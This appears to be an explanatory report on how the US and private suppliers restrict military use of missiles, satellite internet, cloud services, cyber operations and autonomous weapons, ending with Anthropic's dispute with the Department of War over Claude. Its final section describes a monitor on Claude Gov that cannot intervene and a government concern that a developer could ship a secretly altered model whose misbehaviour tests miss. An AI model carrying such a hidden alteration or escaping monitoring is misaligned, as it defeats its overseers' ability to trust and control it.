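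Ukraine's dependence on American targeting data gave the United States a veto over a weapon that it had neither made nor supplied. Ukraine still needed Britain's permission, but that was no longer enough. The arrangement resembled the two-key system for the Thor missiles in reverse, since Washington could stop a British weapon by withholding information. Ukraine could in principle have launched a Storm Shadow without the data, but it would have risked wasting a scarce missile on the wrong building or losing it to defences that American satellites could have revealed.

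In October 2025 the Journal reported, in an article carried by To Vima, that authority over these strikes had passed from Hegseth to General Alexus Grynkewich, the head of US European Command. On 21 October Ukraine hit an explosives and rocket fuel plant in Bryansk with a Storm Shadow. Two American officials said that the Pentagon had approved no such attack before the transfer. The rule still required American approval, but a different official now gave it. An officer responsible for Europe may have been more willing to approve strikes than the defence secretary, but the transfer also coincided with Trump's attempt to push Russia into negotiations.

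Trump (2025), in *Statement on Ukraine's Use of Long-Range Missiles*, called the report "fake news" and said that the United States had nothing to do with the missiles. His denial is hard to reconcile with the detailed accounts of the review, although those accounts came from anonymous officials. A NATO spokesman, Colonel Martin O'Donnell, said that Ukraine did not need NATO's permission to strike deep inside Russia. That was true of Ukraine's own drones and missiles, which the review did not cover.

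On 18 November, Ukraine's General Staff officially confirmed for the first time that it had fired ATACMS at military targets in Russia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine confirms use of US-made ATACMS on Russia*. By then Ukraine had few of the missiles left. In August 2026 the State Department published documents on the possible transfer of 70 more, with 12 launchers, according to РБК-Україна's *ATACMS для України* (2026). Seventy missiles would not sustain a long campaign, but Washington was considering supplying more of a weapon whose use inside Russia it had blocked for much of 2025.

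### Did the relaxations provoke Russia?

Biden's officials defended the limits mainly by warning of a wider war, a fear that Moscow encouraged. In June 2024, after the permission for Kharkiv, President Vladimir Putin suggested that Russia might supply long-range weapons to others for attacks on the countries arming Ukraine. In September he said that strikes with Western long-range missiles would put NATO at war with Russia, arguing that Ukraine could not carry them out without Western satellite data and NATO personnel to program the missiles. Putin could therefore cite the same dependence that gave Washington its veto as grounds for treating the United States as a participant.

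Putin formally lowered the threshold for using nuclear weapons on the day of the first ATACMS strike (Arhirova and Novikov, 2024, *Ukraine fires US-made longer-range missiles into Russia for first time*). Two days later Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and Putin called the attack a response to the Western missiles. After the Storm Shadow strike of October 2025, he warned mainly about the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile with a range of more than 1,000 miles that Ukraine wanted but did not get. In November 2025 the Russian defence ministry claimed that it had shot down the ATACMS fired that month and then hit their launchers.

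Russia did not openly attack a NATO country after any of these steps. This is strong evidence against the prediction that ATACMS strikes inside Russia would quickly lead to war with NATO, but much weaker evidence against the fear that each step carried a small risk. If each of the four relaxations (May 2024, November 2024, October 2025 and November 2025) had a 10 percent chance of causing a wider war, there would still be about a 66 percent chance that none of them did (0.9⁴). If the risk had been 50 percent each time, that chance would be about 6 percent.

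The record therefore rules out a high risk, but not a smaller one that a cautious president would still take seriously. It also shows only what happened when Washington moved slowly and supplied few missiles. Biden first allowed rockets near one stretch of the border, then waited almost six months before allowing ATACMS. As with Johnson's bombing of North Vietnam, nobody can tell whether the gradual approach prevented a crisis or only gave the enemy time to prepare.

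Ukraine's use of its own weapons weakens the case for the limits. By 2024 Ukrainian drones were hitting oil refineries and air bases much deeper inside Russia than ATACMS could reach, and Russia had not responded by attacking NATO. Evidently Moscow would not go to war with NATO over distance alone. The remaining concern was American involvement in the attacks, but Russia had tolerated extensive American involvement in attacks on Crimea, which it regards as its own territory. After November 2024, the best argument for keeping the limits was that Ukraine might gain little from lifting them.

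Colby made roughly this argument about Ukraine's deep strikes in general on 17 November 2026. He told a meeting of Ukraine's supporters in Brussels that the strikes "have not been effective in driving an end to the war", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges Ukraine backers to prioritize front-line gear* (2026). He thought attacks on civilian businesses, such as the online retailer Wildberries, had probably hardened Russian opinion and made the Kremlin more willing to escalate. Ukraine says Wildberries sells equipment and components that the Russian army uses, but the company denies this. Colby wanted supporters to concentrate on the front line and on medium-range strikes against Russian supply routes.

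In a fuller account of the speech in a Bulgarian news report, *Заместникът на Хегсет с критика срещу Украйна* (2026), he said that Russia might have the advantage in an exchange of long-range strikes. He added that Ukraine should not have to accept restrictions on how it fights.

Trump objected for a different reason. He demanded that Ukraine stop attacking Russian refineries because, he said, the attacks were causing a worldwide diesel shortage. His complaint concerned fuel prices and had little to do with the danger of a wider war. Only a year earlier he had reportedly approved sharing targeting data for such attacks. If he was right about the shortage, the strikes were doing serious damage. Like the 1966 raids on North Vietnam's fuel depots, they could still have failed to slow Russia's army, because armies get fuel before civilians do.

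### Starlink in 2022

Ukraine targeted the refineries with its own drones, so no end-use restriction on an American weapon applied. Washington did have influence over the communications Ukraine's forces used. SpaceX, the American company that Elon Musk runs, had sent Ukraine terminals for its Starlink satellite internet service within days of the invasion. The Ukrainian army came to depend on them to send messages between units, correct artillery fire and control drones.

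In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive-laden sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in Crimea. In his biography of Musk, published a year later, Walter Isaacson originally wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast while the drones were on their way. Musk denied this, saying that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. The restriction was already in force, and he had wrongly assumed that Musk decided on it that night.

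The correction matters for judging Musk's decision because it means he declined to extend a service into new territory, as a government might decline to supply a longer-range missile, rather than sabotaging an operation in progress. In both versions, the Ukrainian navy's drones lost their connection and washed ashore. The planners apparently did not know where the coverage ended.

Reuters reported a more drastic case in July 2025. At the end of September 2022, during a Ukrainian advance in the south, Musk reportedly ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection. Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with one another, drone crews could not see the enemy, and a Ukrainian officer blamed the outage for the failure to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not specify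 any errors. The outage may have delayed the Russian defeat in the city of Kherson, but Ukraine still recaptured it that November.

At that point neither the American government nor a contract with Ukraine determined where Starlink had to work. Elon Musk could therefore decide where the Ukrainian army could use it, based on his own judgement of the risk of nuclear war. In 2023 the Pentagon began to buy Starlink services for Ukraine under its own contract, which gave the American government control over some of these decisions.

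### Registered terminals

SpaceX could also cut off people who had never been its legitimate customers. Russian troops acquired Starlink terminals through intermediaries and by early 2026 were mounting them on attack drones. After Ukraine asked for help, SpaceX first restricted fast-moving terminals. In February Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX then disconnected terminals in Ukraine that were not on it.

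Russian units lost much of their communication at the front within days. Ukrainian forces advanced in parts of the south soon afterwards, and several analysts thought the cut-off had helped them, though other causes are possible. Some Ukrainian units also lost their connection because they had not registered in time. A location boundary would not have worked, because both armies were using Starlink along the same front line. Registration let SpaceX tell them apart, provided that the Ukrainian list was correct.

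### Starshield in the autumn of 2026

By 2026 Ukrainian forces were also using Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink. On the night of 14 October, terminals on fast-moving drones lost their connection without warning. According to h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026), several missions failed that night. Service soon returned, but only for terminals moving at up to 160 kilometres an hour, and some users had trouble at 110 or 120.

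In the Reuters report *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, Banco and Slattery (2026) traced the order to the White House through two American officials and a Western one, who did not identify the person who gave it. A senior American official said that the president had never made such a request, and the White House did not answer when asked whether someone else there had. Musk wrote that the American government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits were for the military or the president to decide.

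The contract supports Musk on this point. According to Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026), the Pentagon orders the service through an office of the US Space Force and can change the terms without new authority from Congress. Ukraine, which had depended on Musk's judgement in 2022, now depended on the White House's and had no better right to an explanation.

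The timing suggests that the White House wanted to stop the attacks on refineries. On 9 October, five days before the outage, Trump's advisers Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff told Ukrainian officials in Miami that Washington was frustrated with the attacks. They also disclosed a deal under which Russia would supply more than 2.25 million barrels of diesel. No official has confirmed the connection. If that was the motive, the White House was using a service to restrict what Ukraine did with weapons the United States had not supplied.

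The speed limit applied to a terminal regardless of what the drone carrying it was used for, so a restriction that may have been meant to protect Russian refineries also weakened the defence of Ukrainian cities. Ukraine uses fast interceptor drones against Russia's Shahed attack drones, which cruise at roughly 185 kilometres an hour. An interceptor limited to 160 cannot catch a Shahed from behind.

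The dispute continued into November. Zelensky said on the 14th that his forces had been without Starshield for five days, according to TASS's *US supports Kiev’s ability to launch strikes deep into Russia*. TASS is a Russian state agency, and its headline misrepresents Colby, who referred in the article to medium-range strikes. But the Los Angeles Times also reports Zelensky's warning that the restrictions were causing deaths and could weaken the protection of power plants before winter. Colby would not discuss Starshield. He said only that the United States was taking steps consistent with its support for Ukraine's defence and for medium-range strikes.

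### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

A private supplier can also withdraw a service because of what the customer does with it. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud computers in Europe. Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

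Microsoft opened an inquiry, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. The company relied on its own business records, including those on the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. It did not examine the recordings, because its privacy commitments prevent it from looking at a customer's content. Like the American arms inspectors, Microsoft could measure what its customer used more easily than it could establish why.

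The journalists also reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's computers within days of the first article, well before Smith's announcement, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, the decision deprived Unit 8200 of one supplier and caused it some trouble, but probably did not end the surveillance. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The case shows that a contract can let a company restrict a customer when the company's own government has not used its power to do so. The US government had placed no comparable limit on the unit.

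### A delivered missile and a running service

Once a supplier has delivered a missile, it cannot prevent the customer from using it unless it has built in a lock or still controls something the missile needs. The United States faced this problem with ATACMS, and overcame it through the Pentagon's review and Ukraine's need for further help. A supplier keeps control of a service while the customer is using it. SpaceX could change a setting overnight, and restore part of the service a day or so later, without recovering any equipment or proving that Ukraine had broken a promise.

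The comparison with *g* and *D* applies differently to a service. The supplier can make a forbidden strike impossible beforehand, so it does not have to detect the strike and then decide whether to punish it, and the customer cannot choose to strike anyway and accept the punishment. Control of a service is therefore closer to a technical lock than to an end-use promise, except that the supplier can close this lock at any time after delivery.

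A supplier often has less precise control over the use of a service than over the use of a weapon. A government that reviews missile strikes can approve a strike on one arsenal and refuse a strike on another, because it receives each target for approval. SpaceX can restrict Starlink by area, speed or terminal, but none of these shows whether a drone using the service is about to hit a refinery or a Shahed drone. To make finer distinctions, a supplier has to watch what its customer is doing, which an army has good reasons to keep secret. Targeting data fall between the two cases, because the supplier must know the target before it can provide the data.

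The harm from a cut-off also depends on what else the customer can use. Unit 8200 could rent storage from another company, but Ukraine had no ready substitute for thousands of satellites in low orbit and could not quickly replace American targeting data. But repeated restrictions give a customer reason to pay for alternatives, even inferior ones. Ukraine built its own long-range drones while Washington was still deciding how far American missiles could fly. By late 2026 those drones could reach targets throughout Russia. Trump had no contractual right to forbid the attacks, so he had to demand that Ukraine stop them.

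## How do approval rules limit cyber operations and autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon's 2025 review process for Ukrainian missile strikes did not ban ATACMS strikes inside Russia, but for months the Pentagon approved none. The United States applies similar approval rules to its own forces. Even where no rule forbids it, a unit may need the consent of several senior officials to disable an enemy's computers, as may a service that wants to build a drone that picks its own targets.

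### How a procedure can act as a ban

An approval rule can leave a capability unused even if each approver rarely refuses. Suppose six offices must agree to an operation, each agrees to nine proposals in ten, and they decide independently. All six will agree to only 53 percent of proposals (0.9⁶). If the offices share the same concerns, their refusals will overlap and more proposals will pass.

Delay further reduces the chance that a proposal leads to an operation. A hacker's way into an enemy network can close at any time, for example when the owner updates the software. Suppose the access lasts 30 days on average and has the same chance of closing each day. If six offices review the proposal one after another and take ten days each, the answer comes after 60 days, when the chance that the access still exists is about 14 percent (e^(−60/30)). Only about 7 percent of proposals are then both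 approved and still possible to carry out. If the offices review the proposal at the same time, the answer takes ten days and that share rises to 38 percent. Removing one office from the original sequence would raise it only to 11 percent. The inputs are invented, but they show how speeding up the procedure can allow more operations than removing a veto.

Senior approvers also have little time. A committee that can examine two proposals a week will approve at most about a hundred a year, however good they are. Staff who expect a long wait and a probable refusal may stop asking, so the rule can limit operations without any recorded refusals.

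American bases had approval delays with equipment for stopping drones. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on these delays, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum covered permission to connect to military networks and use radio frequencies, as well as weapons safety and legal reviews. Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and anyone who has waited 30 days for an answer must notify the secretary's office.

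The department hoped to cut one of these approvals from months to days or weeks, according to its announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth was trying to get more out of existing equipment by shortening the wait for permission, and he left the rules on operational use as they were.

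### Directive 20

President Barack Obama signed a secret order on cyber operations, *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, in October 2012. It distinguished spying on a computer from producing a "cyber effect", which meant manipulating, disrupting or destroying computers, their data or the equipment they control. Most of its rules concerned effects outside the American government's own networks.

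An operation needed the president's specific approval if it was "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences". These consequences included deaths, major retaliation against the United States, significant damage to property, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. The head of the department planning the operation judged how likely such consequences were. Even spying needed the president's approval if it carried such a risk.

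The rule on consent was harder to satisfy. The United States had to get permission from any country where it expected effects, and from any country that hosted the American computers it would use. A hostile government would never agree to an attack on its own network. Planners did not need consent in self-defence or in a military action that the president had already approved. In other cases, acting without consent required an exception from the president, which senior officials first had to recommend. A peacetime attack on a foreign state's network therefore normally went to the president, even if the expected damage was small. This helps explain why a Nextgov report, summarised by i360Gov, described White House approval as necessary in most cases.

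Planners also had to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and other departments, including State, Justice and Homeland Security. A working group of officials from these bodies discussed policy disputes. Any dispute it could not settle went to a more senior group, then to a committee of deputy department heads, and finally to the heads themselves. Even a department without a formal veto could delay an operation by objecting and sending the dispute upwards.

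Directive 20's emergency exception let the defence secretary respond to an imminent threat or an ongoing attack without waiting for the president, but only with non-lethal action that was unlikely to have significant consequences. The exception therefore did not cover the operations most likely to need the president's attention.

### What central approval protects

A unit that attacks a foreign server gets the credit for disabling it, but much of the harm may fall on others. The owner will look for the way in and close it, and an intelligence agency that was secretly reading messages on the same server, perhaps without the unit's knowledge, will lose its source. Directive 20 required officials to weigh the possible loss of intelligence, the risk of retaliation, the stability of the internet and "unwelcome norms of international behavior", since other states could cite an American attack to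 justify their own. They also had to consider effects far from the target, because computers in many countries share the same networks.

The diplomatic problem arose in 2016, when US Cyber Command, which runs the US military's cyber operations, attacked Islamic State propaganda on servers in several countries. The Washington Post later reported that officials had first argued over whether to warn those countries' governments, some of them allies. A warning could have given the operation away, but an ally that discovered an unannounced attack might have become less willing to share intelligence.

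These are good reasons for someone outside the military unit to examine a proposal, but weaker reasons for a long sequence of committees. The committees may also give too little weight to delay, because nobody is blamed for harm that an operation would have prevented if it had been approved.

### The delegation of 2018

President Donald Trump rescinded Directive 20 in August 2018. CyberScoop reported that critics had blamed the old process for unnecessary delay, while supporters valued it as a way to consider an attack's repercussions. The directive's replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, is secret and known mainly from officials' descriptions. The Defense Department's general counsel said that it "allows for the delegation of well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations, according to MeriTalk. On this description, the president can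 set limits for a group of operations once, and the secretary can approve individual operations within them. As with Eisenhower's advance authorisation for nuclear weapons, someone below the president has to judge whether a case falls within the limits.

Congress removed a legal obstacle in the same month. American law requires the president to sign a written finding before a covert action, an operation abroad in which the government means to hide its role. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but it was unclear whether a secret cyber operation away from any battlefield qualified. Section 1632 of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year counted secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities. The co-chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to develop a cyber strategy, wrote to President Joe Biden that this section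 affirmed the defence secretary's authority to conduct military operations in cyberspace.

A senior White House cybersecurity official claimed in 2019 that the new approval process was much quicker and had brought "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. The senior civilian in Army Cyber Command's offensive battalion also welcomed the looser rules. General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, told senators in March 2021 that his forces had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 election.

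Nobody published a comparable count for the years under Directive 20, so the increase cannot be calculated. The claims also come from officials whose organisations had granted or received the new freedom. Other changes happened at about the same time. Borghard and Lonergan, two scholars at the Army Cyber Institute, mention that Cyber Command had become a full combatant command in May 2018, and a stronger command might have done more even under the old rules. Decisions very probably became faster because fewer people had to be involved. The public does not know how many more operations resulted, or how many intelligence sources were lost because of them.

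Congress could not check these claims at first, because its members did not see the memorandum for more than a year. After reading it, Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman who served on the Solarium commission, said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. His reaction is useful evidence because he belonged to the opposition party and had no part in writing the policy.

In 2022 the Biden administration considered giving the State Department more influence over decisions about cyber operations. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman and co-chair of the commission, credited Memorandum 13 with "speed and agility", according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022). He objected that consulting more departments during an operation would put national security at risk, SC Media reports.

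The approach now extends to private companies. On 12 August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies spy on and attack foreign criminal groups' computers under federal direction and control, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). Officials from the Justice Department and Homeland Security will run the programme, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026) reports. The law firm Wiley says in its alert *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* that the companies need the government's written approval before they disrupt or destroy anything, and that the process is similar in many respects to that of Memorandum 13. Some of these companies presumably had the skills already, so how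 much they can now do will depend largely on how quickly officials answer their requests.

### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The main American approval rule for autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, applies before a weapon reaches the troops. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires a rigorous review of some weapons and exempts others. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, although many people believe it does. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive.

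The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on one tank in a column chosen by the operator is therefore semi-autonomous. A missile sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator has chosen a class of target rather than a specific group.

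The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are equipment rather than people. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and some non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, when used against equipment. The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or autonomous cyber tools. A program that chose and attacked computers by itself would need approval under the cyber rules instead.

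Other autonomous weapons need two reviews, one before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must agree each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
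| Human control | The design allows human judgment, and the weapon stops or asks for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise judgment with the actual weapon and training |
| Failures | The design makes failures unlikely and limits the harm they do | Protection against tampering and hacking is in place, and someone monitors for new risks |
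| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or environment requires new reviews, though the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in urgent cases. The reviewers have to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still letting the weapon do its job, but they do not have to eliminate all risk. The directive rules out "never engaging targets" as a way to meet the standard.

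It is hard to know how often the reviews have stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop (2023) found the department unwilling to discuss the reviews about nine months after the revision. If no weapon was refused, the reviews may have been easy to pass, or the services may have dropped doubtful designs early or kept to exempt ones.

### Aegis and its automatic mode

Some exempt weapons have been in service for decades. Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, has a fully automatic mode. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes how Aegis works in *Army of None* (2018). The crew enters rules, called doctrine statements, that define which approaching objects to treat as threats by features such as speed and direction. In the most automatic mode, Aegis fires at objects that match these rules unless someone intervenes. In other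 modes, a sailor has to approve each launch.

The best mode depends on the situation. A missile flying just above the sea at three times the speed of sound will arrive about half a minute after it is detected 30 kilometres away. If several come at once, the crew may not have time to approve each shot. Near a busy air route in peacetime, the automatic mode could endanger airliners, so a captain has good reason to leave it off. Although the equipment is the same in both places, orders and doctrine determine whether the crew may use its automatic mode.

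Directive 3000.09 also bases its approval requirements on what a system is used for. An exemption covers supervised automatic defence of a crewed ship against incoming missiles. A commander who wanted to use the same mode to hunt enemy ships would need specific approval, even though the system was unchanged.

Human approval does not guarantee a good decision. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but sailors told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and he authorised the launch. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would have made no difference.

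### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left the term unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clarify it.

The vagueness has a practical justification. A captain who studies the surrounding traffic, writes the firing rules and watches the screen may exercise enough judgment over a defensive missile without approving each launch. The same supervision might be far too little for a drone that searches a town for gunmen. A fixed rule requiring approval of every shot would make the missile useless in a mass attack, while a rule loose enough for the missile could be dangerous if applied to the drone.

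The drawback of this flexibility is that three officials can decide in private what is appropriate, and their successors can decide differently under the same wording. The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons raises a similar difficulty, since it determines whether the three officials review a weapon at all. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

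### The rules in 2026

In April 2026 the American military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carries its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions today and envisages AI initiating them in future while humans monitor. It adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine and the official's statement can both be accurate, because human approval of each strike may be current practice even though Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

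On 5 June Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the purpose is the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, within a broader policy of removing unnecessary barriers to AI. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the department would protect troops and allies if the new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply.

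Meanwhile, the department was preparing to use more autonomous weapons. In the autumn, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the work to set it up.

Oversight staffing did not grow to match. In October GAO, the congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps to teach those principles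 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and the directive's reviewers have to check weapons against the department's responsible AI strategy. A shortage of experts can lengthen a review or lead officials to approve a weapon that nobody has examined properly.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version of the 2027 defence authorisation act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. This version would write the existing review into law and specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The committee also wanted a register of failures and near misses, and a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's shorter text would require the Pentagon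 to update its own directive and leave it more discretion. Liang thought the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress.

The Senate version would make the limit more durable. Trump could replace Directive 20 and order a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in 90 days on his own authority, but he could not repeal a statute. The supervision requirement could also be stricter than the 2023 directive. Drones that can continue an attack alone are valuable because enemy jamming often cuts the link to their operators. The law could forbid this use if it required that an operator be able to intervene throughout an attack. If it required supervision only until launch, it would still allow this use, and the new definition would change much less.

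## Can an AI developer limit how armed forces use its model?

An AI developer can forbid military uses by contract, but it may have no way to enforce the contract once its model is running on the armed forces' own systems. The leading example is a dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the large language model Claude, and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write software, and they can carry out tasks on their own when given access to other programs. The most detailed account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits on 27 August 2026 without a trial, because the two sides agreed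 on the main facts.

### The terms of 2025

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A defence security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into its work.

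The partners that ran these platforms had agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these prohibitions were in force, the department gave Claude high security approvals and recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supplier.

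### A limit without a lock

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, it runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and it binds customers to a usage policy. Claude Gov has much weaker safeguards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot change what the model does. Lin therefore called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit" for military users.

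The government did not dispute that Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving. SpaceX could cut off a Starlink terminal, and Microsoft could consult its billing records, but Anthropic had neither kind of control.

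A developer's limit on military use looks very weak under the test for end-use restrictions, which compares the gain from a breach with the expected loss of supplies. Anthropic could refuse to provide its next model, which would have been a large loss because developers keep releasing better ones. But it had almost no chance of detecting a forbidden use unless somebody told it.

The department nevertheless spent months trying to remove the two prohibitions, which suggests that it expected to obey them. This is plausible because, in a large organisation, lawyers and contractors would have had to go along with a breach, and any of them could have objected or told the press.

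### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

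Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December to 4 March. Michael is also one of the three officials who must agree, under Directive 3000.09, before the more sensitive autonomous weapons enter formal development.

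Amodei had different reasons for the two prohibitions. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His main objection to surveillance was that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing law. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

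Tests can help to settle the reliability argument, which will weaken if models improve. The legal argument gets stronger with more capable models, because they make more surveillance practical. Testing Claude cannot settle the legal argument, since people who agree about what the model can do may still disagree about what the government should be allowed to do with it.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, designating it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department and its contractors. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production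 Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, but that it "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

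Hegseth signed two formal designations on 3 March under separate statutes. The first relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military's national security systems. The second used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets federal agencies exclude a supplier even as a subcontractor. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received notice under the 2018 act on 4 March. It received the determination behind that notice on 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

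Anthropic estimated that the penalties together would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the two-year contract it lost. More than a hundred business customers also contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

### The case that Anthropic was a risk

Michael set out the government's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped this claim in the California case. It told Lin that its true concern was that Anthropic might deliver a secretly altered replacement, not that it could access deployed models.

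Any developer could train a model to misbehave in ways that tests fail to reveal, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The government therefore had to argue that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its rivals. It relied on Anthropic's public criticism and on three pieces of evidence from its dealings with the company.

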